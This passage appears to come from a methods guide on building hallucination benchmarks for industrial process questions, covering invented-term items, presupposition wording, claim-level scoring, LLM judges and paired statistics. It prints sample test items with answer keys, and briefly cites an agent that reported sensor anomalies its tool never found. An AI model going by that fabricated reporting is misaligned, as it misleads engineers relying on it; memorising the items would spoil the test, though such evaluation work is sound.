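Some questions should have no answer, to test whether a model declines when it should. The easiest way to write one is to invent a process. Jung and Gonen invented terms by recombining parts of real ones, and two readers found them about as plausible as rare real terms. "Arc-bed coking" is a made-up name of this kind. The answer key can mark any figure a model gives for it as a hallucination.

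Newer models still treat some made-up terms as real. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether such terms existed, it wrongly accepted 6.3 percent of them. When they asked what the terms meant, it explained 41.6 percent.

Invented names also give some idea of how a model treats rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of terms, how often models declined to answer questions about invented names correlated well with how often they declined for rare real names (0.78), but poorly with how often they declined for common ones (0.31). Invented names are therefore useful in a narrow field, where there may not be enough obscure processes with reliable answers.

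The key has to cover two kinds of awkward reply. A model may answer about a real process with a similar name without saying so, for example by giving the temperature of ordinary coking for "arc-bed coking". Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. A model may also decline to answer and then add something false. Of the 64 responses they read in which a model declined, 11 contained false information about a related subject. The key should therefore have separate entries for "declined" and "said nothing false".

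A second type of unanswerable question is about a figure that nobody has published, such as one plant's chloromethane emissions in a particular month. The evaluator can't prove that no source exists, so the key should record where and when someone looked. Invented names need the same caution, because a web search suggested that 4.6 percent of the names Jung and Gonen rechecked existed after all.

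Questions about invented processes need controls too. In Jung and Gonen's test, the models that most often declined to answer about invented names also tended to decline more often about common real ones. A good control is a real process with an unfamiliar name, such as Greenawalt pan sintering, an early method that sintered ore in batches. If a model says this process doesn't exist, it is too cautious.

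### Varying the wording and the rarity

A user who already believes something false may ask about it in a leading way. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims to models at five strengths of wording. Applied to the false claim about air, these would be:

1. Neutral: "Does a sinter plant keep air out of the bed?"
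2. Mild: "I think sinter plants keep air out of the bed. Is that right?"
3. Firm: "What evidence shows that sinter plants keep air out of the bed?"
4. Request: "Write a short report on how sinter plants keep air out of the bed."
5. Demand: "I need that report now, with citations."

Even with reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent at the strongest wording. The models tested included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been replaced, so the five levels of wording are now more useful than the rates. True claims should also be tested at all five levels, because reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7 to 67.2 percent but lowered it on true ones from 76.8 to 69.8 percent.

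A distracting word can also cause a model to answer wrongly. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. For sintering, the distracting word is "coke". An evaluator could describe a plant that mixes coke with ore fines and ignites the mixture, then ask what the plant makes.

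Rarity is harder to vary, because nobody outside the developer can count how often a fact appears in a model's training data. Searching public text collections gives a rough estimate. Jung and Gonen classed a term as common if it appeared at least 500 times in such a collection and as rare if it appeared no more than 15 times. The evaluator should search for the fact as well as the process, since a statement about the chlorine in sinter may be rare even though the word "sinter" is common.

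The evidence that models favour popular answers is mixed. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in roughly 40 to 70 percent of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the right answer. That figure means little without knowing how often the possible wrong answers were more popular than the right one. In Hu and colleagues' test, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Including both common and rare facts is safer than assuming which will cause more errors.

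### Eight items on three processes

The set below applies all of this to sintering, coking and electric-arc steelmaking. If an item names several processes, the evaluator asks about each in a separate conversation.

| Item | Question | Correct answer | Answer that suggests a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pair | What part does air play inside the material as it heats in iron-ore sintering? In by-product coking? | Sintering: it flows through the bed and burns the coke breeze. Coking: none. | "None" for sintering |
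| 2. Pair, with a third process | What is the main solid feed of iron-ore sintering? Of coking? Of electric-arc steelmaking? | Iron-ore fines; coal; mostly steel scrap | Coal or scrap for sintering |
| 3. Control | Where does most of the sinter go next? Most of the coke? | The blast furnace, for both | None |
| 4. Cause | Why does a sinter bed go on burning after it has passed the ignition burners? | Its coke breeze burns in the air drawn through it. | Hot flues, an arc or more burners |
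| 5. Cause | Where does the chlorine in a sinter plant's exhaust come from? | The ore, the coke and recycled residues | PVC in scrap steel |
| 6. False premise, with a true control | Why must a sinter plant keep air out of the bed? Why must a by-product coke oven keep air out? | Sintering: it must not. Coking: the coal would burn. | An explanation of why air would spoil the sinter |
| 7. Rarer fact | What happens to VOC emissions if a sinter plant burns coal instead of coke breeze? | They rise, because coal contains more volatile matter. | "The plant recovers the vapours as tar and gas" |
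| 8. No answer | How hot does arc-bed coking run? | The model knows of no such process. | The temperature of ordinary coking or of an arc furnace |

Items 1 and 6 test the same fact. If a model describes the use of air correctly in item 1 but explains in item 6 why the plant keeps air out, it has the correct information but still accepted the question's false premise. If it gets both items wrong, it may be confusing sintering with coking.

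### What the answer key records

For each fact, the key should give the source, the plant, the conditions, the date and the unit. The entry for item 7 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Total VOCs rise when coal replaces coke powder |
| Source | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Plant | Laboratory sinter cup, not a working plant |
| Conditions | Same apparatus, with only the fuel changed |
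| Date | Published in 2025 |
| Unit and values | Grams per tonne of sinter: 18.78 with coke, 378.27 with coal |
| Accept | Any clear statement that emissions rise; no figure needed |

The chloromethane figure in Chat-ISV appears with two different units, which shows what can happen when a number is repeated without this information. Dates matter most for rules and standards. Liu, Cui and colleagues describe a chat model that recommended nickel plating for titanium fasteners on a Boeing 787. They call this a hallucination, partly because a Chinese aviation standard that took effect in December 2023 prohibits it. They would need to explain in their answer key why a Chinese standard governs a Boeing aircraft. Also, a model trained before that date could not have learned the rule.

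The evaluator then sorts the claims that a model might make into four classes:

- **Required:** a full answer has to include it.
- **Permitted:** it is correct, but an answer loses nothing by leaving it out.
- **Disputed:** good sources disagree, or the answer depends on the plant.
- **False:** the evidence contradicts it, or it holds only for a related process.

For item 5, the classes could contain these claims:

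| Claim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine arrives with the ore, the coke and recycled residues | Required | It answers the question |
| Some plants add calcium chloride | Permitted | True of those plants only |
| A little may come from plastics, by way of recycled dust | Permitted | Possible, but indirect |
| The ore supplies more than the residues do | Disputed | Depends on what the plant recycles |
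| It comes from PVC in the scrap that the plant sinters | False | Scrap is the feed of an arc furnace |

If a model's answer describes a disputed claim as uncertain, the scorer neither adds nor deducts credit. If the answer presents the claim as settled, the scorer records overconfidence but not a false statement. Next to each false claim, the answer key lists the process for which the claim would be true, if there is one. The scorer needs this label later to calculate how often a model transfers facts from one process to another.

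The models' answers will contain claims that aren't in the key. The experts should classify each new claim without knowing which model produced it, then apply that classification to every model's answers.

### A question with no single answer

A one-word answer key for "Which VOC group is largest in sinter gas?" would mark some well-supported answers wrong, because published measurements support both alkanes and aromatics. The answer can change with the fuel, the recycled material, which compounds were measured, whether amounts are compared by mass or volume, and whether PAHs count as VOCs.

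Naming a study in a question gives it one correct answer. For example, the answer to "Which group was largest in the 2022 measurements from North China?" is alkanes. But without access to the paper, the model is being tested on whether it can recall that one paper, so the question is useful only when the evaluator supplies it.

A better closed-book version is "Which VOC groups have studies found to be the largest in the exhaust of iron-ore sinter plants, and why might the results differ?" The required claims are that alkanes and aromatics have each been found to be the largest group and that the result depends on at least one named condition, such as the fuel. Specific shares are permitted if the model attributes them to the right study. The unqualified claim "Aromatics are the largest group" is disputed. "The VOCs come mainly from paint on the scrap" is false because it describes arc steelmaking.

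A claim that oxygenated VOCs are the largest group is harder to classify. None of the three sets of measurements discussed earlier supports it, but three studies are too few to rule it out for every sinter plant. The experts would need to search further before calling it false.

Facts about feed and equipment avoid most of this trouble because they largely define the process. A unit that heats coal in a sealed oven isn't a sinter plant, however its operators run it. The composition of the exhaust can change when a plant switches fuel or recycles a different dust, so experts can take much longer to agree on the exhaust than on the feed.

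The drawback is that stable facts also tend to be well known, so the best models may get nearly all of them right. Item 7 is a compromise that asks whether emissions rise or fall rather than how large they are, so the answer should be the same across plants even though the measured amounts will differ.

### Settling disagreements between experts

At least two experts should classify the claims independently, working from the sources rather than from memory. If they disagree, a third expert should read the same sources. If the disagreement is due to conflicting measurements, such as those of a sinter plant's stack emissions, the experts should label the claim disputed rather than vote, because a vote can't show which measurements are right.

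Experts can disagree a good deal when they have no detailed key. Su and colleagues had four experts grade 100 questions on a three-point scale with general descriptions, and their scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77. Only two of the experts gave any zeros, the mark for a clear factual error, and they gave nine between them. A list of false claims for each question would have left less room for differences in strictness.

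The experts should also have no stake in the result, which rules out anyone who built a system under test. Before any model sees the questions, an engineer who didn't write them should take the test without the key. If a sintering specialist gets a question wrong, the question and its answer should be checked again.

Liu, Cui and colleagues had their reviewers check a sample of the questions for factual accuracy, clear wording, practical relevance and suitable difficulty. Their pool was too large to review in full, but the experts can check every question in a set of a few dozen.

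### Questions that test only one document

Some questions that seem to test industrial knowledge can be answered only by someone who has read a particular paper. When Wang, Li and colleagues filtered IndustrialKnowEval, they rejected questions whose answers relied on a figure, a name or an experimental setup found only in the source document. Two experts checked each question, and either could reject it.

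Item 7 passes this test, even though its evidence comes from one laboratory, because an engineer who knows that coal contains more volatile matter than coke can work out the answer. The question "By how many grams per tonne did VOCs rise?" would fail.

### Leaks and questions written by a model

Once questions and answers are on the public web, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not. Su and colleagues have published their sintering question along with the models' answers and Chat-ISV's reply, so a good answer to it from a future model would prove little. The evaluator should keep at least part of the set private and write new question-and-answer pairs from the table for later rounds.

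It is fine for a model to have learned from the papers and textbooks behind the answer key, since a closed-book test is meant to measure that knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues checked whether models were reciting these sources. On average, 0.09 percent of the short word or character sequences in an open answer also appeared in the source passage, and only 100 of 188,719 answers reached 10 percent. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely, but this check can't detect whether a model had seen the facts or the questions in different wording.

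Using a model to write the questions saves time but can bias the test in favour of that model or related ones. Wang, Li and colleagues compared questions written by Qwen-Plus and Claude and found no clear sign of this, but with only 300 extra questions they could have missed a small bias.

A more serious problem for a test of transfers is that the model writing the questions may make the same mistakes as the model under test. If it wrongly attributes the chlorine in sinter gas to PVC, it could put that in the key as the right answer. A person should therefore write the key from the sources. A model, preferably from a different developer than the models being tested, can still suggest rewordings and extra wrong options.

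Gardner and colleagues advise against trying questions on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong, because the set then reflects that one model's weaknesses. They accept trying a few early items on a model to see which subjects deserve more attention.

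## Scoring the answers and comparing two systems

If each answer gets a single mark, a low score could mean that the answer contained a false claim, left out what the user needed or offered no guess. An engineer would want to know which. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by scoring each claim in an answer against the key.

### Scoring claim by claim

The scorer first splits the answer into claims, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. "By-product coke ovens keep air out and heat the coal for most of a day" contains two claims, since either could be wrong without the other.

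Suppose a model is asked where the chlorine in a sinter plant's exhaust comes from, and gives this made-up answer: "It comes from PVC in the scrap steel that the plant sinters. Some also arrives with the iron ore, and a few plants add calcium chloride." The scorer would mark it as follows.

| Claim | Class in the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PVC in the scrap that the plant sinters supplies chlorine | False; belongs to electric-arc steelmaking | One false claim |
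| Some chlorine arrives with the ore | Required | One required fact covered |
| A few plants add calcium chloride | Permitted | No credit gained or lost |

Two of the three claims are correct, so factual precision is 2/3. The key requires three sources of chlorine (the ore, the coke and recycled residues) and the answer names one, so factual recall is 1/3.

The PVC claim is both an invented cause and a cross-process transfer, so the scorer should give it both labels but count it as one false claim. Such overlaps are common. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) examined records of AI agents carrying out simulated industrial maintenance tasks and found more than one type of hallucination in 48.7 percent of the records that had any.

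Precision depends on how finely the scorer splits the answer. If the PVC sentence becomes two claims ("the plant sinters scrap steel" and "PVC in the scrap supplies the chlorine"), precision drops from 2/3 to 2/4, although the answer hasn't changed. The evaluator should use the same splitting instructions for every model and hide the models' names from the scorer. The share of answers with at least one false claim is a safer main result, because finer splitting rarely changes it.

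A claim that isn't in the answer key may still be true. Jafari and colleagues had a language model label each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by documents it had retrieved. "Not supported" was the largest category for every model and every set of questions, and precision on biographies was 6 to 14 percent. These low figures are probably due more to gaps in the retrieved documents than to the models. In a closed-book test, a claim that isn't in the key should stay unresolved until the experts have classified it.

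Recording the number of claims in each answer shows when a model has covered more facts simply by writing more. On one of the three sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and had the highest recall of the six models (44.4 percent) but the lowest precision (28.6 percent). GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6 percent), with higher precision (38.6 percent).

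Some formulas for recall would reward a generic summary. The one in *FactCorrector* divides the number of supported claims by a target number, K, and caps the result at 1. The vague answer about hardening aluminium made three true claims and covered none of the three steps the user needed. With K set at 3, its recall would be:

min(3 ÷ 3, 1) = 1

Matching the answer against a list of required facts correctly gives a recall of zero. Jafari and colleagues also weight each fact by its importance, so missing a central fact lowers recall more than missing a minor one. If the experts gave the ore a weight of 1 and the coke and residues 0.5 each, the chlorine answer's recall would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The experts should set any weights before reading the answers.

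Chen and colleagues object that a flat list of true-or-false claims can't express order or grouping. For example, an answer that puts ageing the aluminium before heating it to 530 °C lists real steps in a useless order. The simplest fix is to add the correct order as a separate required claim.

### Reporting abstentions

An answer that only declines the question makes no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Scoring it as 0 would penalise caution as if it were an error, while scoring it as 1 would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question. Such answers need their own column in the results, next to false claims and omissions.

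The choice of denominator then matters a good deal. Suppose that a model gives 60 correct answers to 100 questions, gives 15 answers with a false claim and declines the other 25. Its error rate could be any of these:

- 15 ÷ 100 = 15 percent of all questions
- 15 ÷ 75 = 20 percent of the questions it attempted
- 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is how AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate

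All three are legitimate, and publishing the counts of 60, 15 and 25 lets a reader calculate whichever is needed.

### The transfer rate

In a multiple-choice test where one wrong option in each question is the related process's answer, the evaluator can measure how far a model's errors point to that process:

transfer rate = wrong choices that match the related process ÷ all wrong choices

Suppose that each question about sintering has three wrong options, one of which is true of coking. A model gets 12 questions wrong and chooses the coking option in 9 of them, a transfer rate of 75 percent. If it had picked among the wrong options at random, about 4 of the 12 would have matched coking. The probability of 9 or more matches by chance is the sum, for k from 9 to 12, of:

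C(12, k) × (1/3)<sup>k</sup> × (2/3)<sup>12 − k</sup>

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 12. The sum is 2,049 ÷ 531,441, or about 0.004. Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, though the rate itself is still imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 percent.

The calculation assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting. But the coking option may sound more technical, or the other two may be implausible. To check, the evaluator can offer the same options in a question about a third process for which the coking option is also wrong. If that option gets as large a share of the wrong answers there, its wording may be why it is chosen.

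The calculation also fails if several questions test the same fact. A model could give the same false answer, that sinter plants keep air out of the bed, to four differently worded questions, and the four matches would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

A good model may also make too few mistakes for the test to detect anything. If it gives only two wrong answers and both match coking, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11. For three matches out of three, it is 0.04. The evaluator needs more questions or harder ones for strong models.

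The evaluator should report the number of transfers as well as the rate, because the rate only shows what share of a model's errors are transfers, and the number is what matters to users. A newer model that makes 4 errors in 100 questions, all of them transfers, has a rate of 100 percent, yet it confuses the processes less often than the model with 9 transfers.

Open answers have no fixed set of wrong options, so there is no chance level to compare with. The scorer can still calculate the share of all false claims that are labelled with a related process, and compare the share of coking facts among false claims about sintering with the share of sintering facts among false claims about coking.

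### The 400 ratings of Chat-ISV

The evaluation by Su and colleagues shows the problems that can arise when one scale covers errors, omissions and abstentions. Four experts each rated Chat-ISV's answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. An answer scored 2 if it was correct, coherent, traceable to evidence and useful. It scored 1 if it was largely correct but lacked depth, missed key details or showed "mild contextual deviation", and 0 if it contained a clear factual error, a severe hallucination or a major inconsistency.

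Of the 400 ratings, 284 (71 percent) were full marks, 107 were half marks and 9 were zeros. The paper's abstract reports "96.93% precision", which could mislead readers into thinking that almost every answer was fully right.

The difference comes from how the paper converts ratings into the terms used to evaluate search engines. A full mark becomes a true positive, a half mark a false negative and a zero a false positive. Precision and recall are then:

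precision = 284 ÷ (284 + 9) = 96.93 percent

recall = 284 ÷ (284 + 107) = 72.63 percent

The precision formula leaves out the half marks, so a system with 10 full marks, 390 half marks and no zeros would have a precision of 100 percent. The recall formula leaves out the zeros, so turning every half mark into a zero would raise recall to 100 percent while making the system much worse.

Su and colleagues' claim that the experts rarely found serious errors is better supported, since only 2.25 percent of the ratings were zeros. But the half marks could include smaller factual errors, because "mild contextual deviation" is vague enough to cover a figure measured under the wrong conditions. The totals do not show how many of the 107 half marks were for omissions and how many for mistakes.

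The scale also has no rating for abstentions. Chat-ISV's non-answer about the emission factor was rated 1, 0 and 1, which the conversion turns into two false negatives and one false positive, and the paper defines a false positive as a severe factual error. This question counts as much as the yes-or-no question "Does the sintering process produce VOCs?", for which all three experts shown in the paper's sample of ratings gave the answer "yes" full marks.

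The experts rated only one system, so there is no other score to compare with the 71 percent. A general chat model might have scored much lower on the same questions, or about the same if many of them were as easy as that one. Blind rating also does little to prevent bias when every answer comes from the same system.

#### Four experts and 100 questions

The 400 ratings are not 400 independent tests. An easy question can earn four full marks at once, and a hard one can lose four. A common approximation for the number of independent ratings is:

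effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of ratings, m is the number of ratings per question and r is the correlation between ratings of the same question. Taking 0.67, the middle of the reported range of correlations between experts, gives:

400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.67) ≈ 133

The margin of error on the 71 percent is then about 7.7 percentage points either way, compared with 4.4 if all 400 ratings were independent.

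The paper presents those correlations as evidence that the experts agreed. They are Pearson correlations, which measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignore any constant difference between them. If one expert scores five answers 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and a harsher expert scores them 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same answer the same score. The paper's formula gives a precision of 100 percent for the first expert's ratings and zero for the second's.

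The real experts differed far less than that. But two of them gave no zeros, so their precision had to be 100 percent however many half marks they gave. Publishing each expert's average score, or a measure of agreement that accounts for how harshly each expert scored, would have shown such differences.

#### The second test

Su and colleagues also tested the system on broader environmental topics, using Wikipedia documents, and obtained another 400 ratings. The published percentages and counts don't match.

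| Second test | Full marks | Half marks | Zeros | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts printed in the paper | 241 | 137 | 22 | 91.6% | 63.8% |
| Counts that fit the published percentages | 246 | 132 | 22 | 91.79% | 65.08% |

With a total of 400 ratings, the two published percentages match only the counts in the second row. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that five ratings changed from full to half marks, or the reverse, between two versions of the analysis, and the authors updated only one set of figures. The published F1 score is 76.18 percent, but the second row gives 76.16. Rounding precision to 91.8 and recall to 65.1 before combining them gives 76.18.

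Five ratings out of 400 hardly affect the result. The paper's explanation for the lower recall matters more. When evidence was thin, it says, Chat-ISV preferred "factually correct summary-level answers or mandatory exits", meaning generic summaries and abstentions. Any of these that earned half marks were left out of the precision figure. With half marks counted, about 60 percent of all ratings were full marks, and the share of zeros had more than doubled, to 5.5 percent.

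### Using a model as the judge

Expert scoring is slow. Badave and colleagues' reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes for each of the 225 agent records. A language model can score thousands of answers in that time, so many evaluators use one as a judge. How far they can trust its scores depends on the task and on whether they need a ranking or an error rate.

#### Judges that rank alike but score differently

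Wang, Li and colleagues provide the largest comparison on industrial questions. Qwen-Plus scored all 188,764 open answers in IndustrialKnowEval against reference answers, and GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Plus then scored the same answers with the same instructions. The table gives differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judges compared | Average difference | Rank correlation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
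| Qwen-Plus minus GPT-6 Sol | 0.140 | 0.831 | 0.694 |
| Qwen-Plus minus Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.138 | 0.893 | 0.734 |
| GPT-6 Sol minus Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.002 | 0.891 | 0.888 |

Rank correlation measures only whether two judges put the answers in a similar order. Intraclass correlation, as used here, also falls when one judge is more generous. The last two rows have almost the same rank correlation, but the intraclass correlation is much lower for the pair that includes Qwen-Plus, because Qwen-Plus gave about 1.4 more points out of 10 than the other judge. The Pearson correlations in Su and colleagues' paper could not show this difference.

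Qwen-Plus's generosity as a judge had little effect on the ranking of the 18 models. It put about 92 percent of all pairs of models in the same order as GPT-6 Sol did, and about 93 percent in the same order as Qwen3.7-Plus did. The generosity did affect other conclusions, such as whether models scored higher on the open engineering questions than on the multiple-choice reasoning questions. All 18 did with Qwen-Plus as judge, but only 13 did with GPT-6 Sol and 12 with Qwen3.7-Plus.

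Three experts also scored 50 of the answers without seeing the models' names or the judges' scores. The experts agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.878). Measured against the experts' average, Qwen-Plus was too generous by 0.088, while Qwen3.7-Plus was too strict by 0.020 and GPT-6 Sol by 0.058. Even so, the ranking closest to the experts' came from GPT-6 Sol, with a correlation of 0.907 compared with about 0.76 for the other two judges. With only 50 answers, though, the intervals for the three judges overlap.

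GPT-6 Sol was also one of the models tested. Compared with Qwen-Plus's scores, its scores shifted by 0.199 in favour of its own answers over those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. That shift is larger than the 0.081 lead that Qwen-Plus gave GPT-5 over GPT-6 Sol on these questions. GPT-6 Sol may favour its own answers, or Qwen-Plus may have undervalued them. The expert check can't settle this because it covered only 50 answers from 18 models, or about three per model. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a judge that isn't in the test. Qwen-Plus showed no sign of favouring models from its own family.

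#### Judges that disagree with experts

In one test, GPT-4o was nearly useless as a judge of a factory assistant's answers. *IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that advises workers on injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a mould. Experts and GPT-4o scored answers out of 10 from three versions of the system, based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

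On 100 simpler tasks, the correlations between the experts' scores and the judge's were −0.14, 0.25 and 0.35 for the three versions. The GPT-4o version, which the experts rated best overall, had the lowest correlation. A correlation can be low because one rater gives nearly every answer a similar mark, which may partly explain this result.

It can't explain the results on 60 harder tasks that each required the assistant to combine two tools. The experts clearly preferred the GPT-4o version and gave it average scores of 9.2, 7 and 5.4 on the three kinds of task. The judge gave the same version only about 3 to 4 on each and ranked the GPT-3.5 Turbo version first.

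Many of the answers contained machine settings that a separate program had calculated from factory data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't verify these numbers without seeing the intermediate steps and was influenced by how reasonable the answers sounded. A newer judge than GPT-4o might do better, but it would still have trouble checking a pressure setting with nothing to compare it to. This is a good reason to give any judge the full answer key.

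#### Errors that a judge misses

Badave and colleagues compared a judge with people on a different task, finding hallucinations in the agent records. Their data set, Trajel, covers 42 tasks such as looking for anomalies in a cooling unit's sensor readings. In one record, the anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the agent reported anomalies.

The judge and a human reviewer each labelled every record, and the reviewers worked without seeing the judge's labels. For the 224 records with complete labels, the results were:

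| | Person found a hallucination | Person found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge found none | 12 | 35 |

They agreed on 176 records, or 78.6 percent. Much of this could be luck, because both found hallucinations in most records. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (0.786 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's F1 score was 0.855, only slightly above the 0.812 that a program would get by flagging every record.

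The judge caught 78 of 95 procedural errors, such as skipping a required step, and 50 of 65 factual ones. It did worst on subtler errors, catching only 4 of 21 logical errors, where a conclusion doesn't follow from what came before, and 3 of 17 references to things that didn't exist. An invented cause often has the form of a logical error, so a judge may miss invented causes too, although this one was reading long agent records, which are harder to check than single answers.

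Some of the disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes. The paper describes the kappa as agreement between annotators, but the kappa measures agreement between a person and a model. The paper gives no figure for how well two people would agree on the same record.

#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If experts have labelled a sample of the answers, the evaluator can adjust the judge's overall figure. The standard correction is:

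true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In Trajel, the judge caught 141 of 153 hallucinations (92.2 percent) and raised a false alarm on 36 of 71 clean records (50.7 percent). If it flagged 60 percent of another system's records, the corrected figure would be:

(0.600 − 0.507) ÷ (0.922 − 0.507) ≈ 0.22

The true rate would be about 22 percent, not 60. The adjustment works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both systems, which the evaluator can check by having experts label some answers from each. It also doesn't show which of the flagged records are wrong.

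The judge can reasonably mark the claims that clearly match the key, while experts read every claim it marks false, every claim it can't classify and a random sample of those it passes. The random sample is the easiest part to skip, but without it the experts won't see the false claims that the judge passed.

### How much a small test can show

If a model makes no errors on 100 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. A model that is wrong 3 percent of the time would get through 100 questions without a mistake with probability:

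0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048

If a system makes no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. With 20 questions, the limit is about 14 percent (the rule gives 15). Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 questions without a mistake. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and an engineer's real questions may be harder or about something else.

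Questions that share a source or a fact provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 100 questions come from 20 papers, five from each, and results within a paper have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45. The upper limit on the error rate when no errors are found then rises from 3 percent to about 6. The same applies to a claim worded at five strengths, repeated runs of one question, and the two halves of a pair.

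To allow for this, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of questions. A computer draws papers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It then recalculates the score from all the questions attached to those papers, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the scores forms the confidence interval. Wang, Li and colleagues used this method with 11,322 source documents and 10,000 resamples. They found no significant difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accuracies of 74.6 and 74.3 percent, even with 32,794 multiple-choice questions.

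Mistakes in calculating uncertainty seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose that a chat model answers 30 of 100 questions wrongly, and a modified version of it answers 15 wrongly. Both answered the same questions, so the evaluator can look at what happened to each one. The modified version fixed 20 of the original errors but got 5 questions wrong that the first version had answered correctly:

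30 − 20 + 5 = 15

McNemar's test uses only the 25 questions on which the two versions differ. If neither version were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would then be about 0.004.

Treating the results as two separate groups of 100 questions would give a probability of about 0.011. That test doesn't account for some questions being hard for both versions, and its result is the same whichever questions make up each version's total.

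| Errors fixed | New errors | Total errors, before and after | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 30 and 15 | 0.00006 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 and 15 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 and 15 | 0.036 |

In the last row, the modified version fixed every original error and introduced 15 new ones. A company that had learned where the original version was unreliable would have to relearn this for the modified version.

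The exact calculation is better than the usual approximation, especially when few answers differ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models' scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on a test of 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, on either side of the customary 0.05 threshold. When a result is this close to the threshold, which side it falls on is a poor basis for a decision.

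The size of the improvement is usually more useful than the probability. In the main example, the error rate fell by 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 24 points. The modified version is very probably better, but the benefit could be anywhere from modest to large.

The evaluator can estimate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 threshold, Kotawala's formula for right-or-wrong answers can be written as:

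N ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here g is the smallest gap worth detecting and d is the share of questions on which the two systems are likely to differ. If g is 15 points and d is 25 percent, N is about 80, so 100 questions are enough. If g is 5 points and d is 15 percent, N is about 460. Most question sets written by hand will detect only large improvements.

Asking both systems the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, a standard formula for separate groups required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 had too few questions to meet the 80 percent target for detecting a gap of the size displayed. On another leaderboard, 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs among the top ten models had too few, and this rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject.

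McNemar's test does not allow for errors that come from the same paper. If five of the 20 fixed errors came from one paper, they may amount to a single improvement counted five times. Resampling whole papers, as before, gives a more realistic interval for the difference. An evaluator who compares several systems also needs a stricter significance threshold. Comparing eight models with one another involves 28 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 one or two would probably look significant by chance. Wang, Li and colleagues divided 0.05 by 17, the number of comparisons they made.

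Before running the test, the evaluator must decide what counts as an error. If an error is any answer with a false claim, replacing that answer with an abstention counts as a fix. If a system fixes 20 errors by this definition, 12 of the fixes might be abstentions and only 8 correct answers. The evaluator should compare the systems separately on false claims, omissions and abstentions, and list the questions whose answers moved from one category to another.

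## Checking an answer when there is no answer key

An engineer who asks a chat model about an unfamiliar process has no answer key, and an evaluator's key may not cover every claim in an answer. Several checks can still help. Most of the automatic ones detect disagreement between repeated answers or between models, so they miss errors that every answer shares.

### Asking the same question ten times

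*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes a check that needs only the model's text. The user asks the same question up to 20 more times, then compares each sentence of the first answer with the new answers. A sentence that the new answers contradict is probably a guess. Checking a ten-sentence answer against 20 others takes 200 comparisons, so people usually use software for this.

Answers can differ in wording without disagreeing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. Their method has three steps:

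1. Ask the model the question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the formula adds up a term for every group:

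semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

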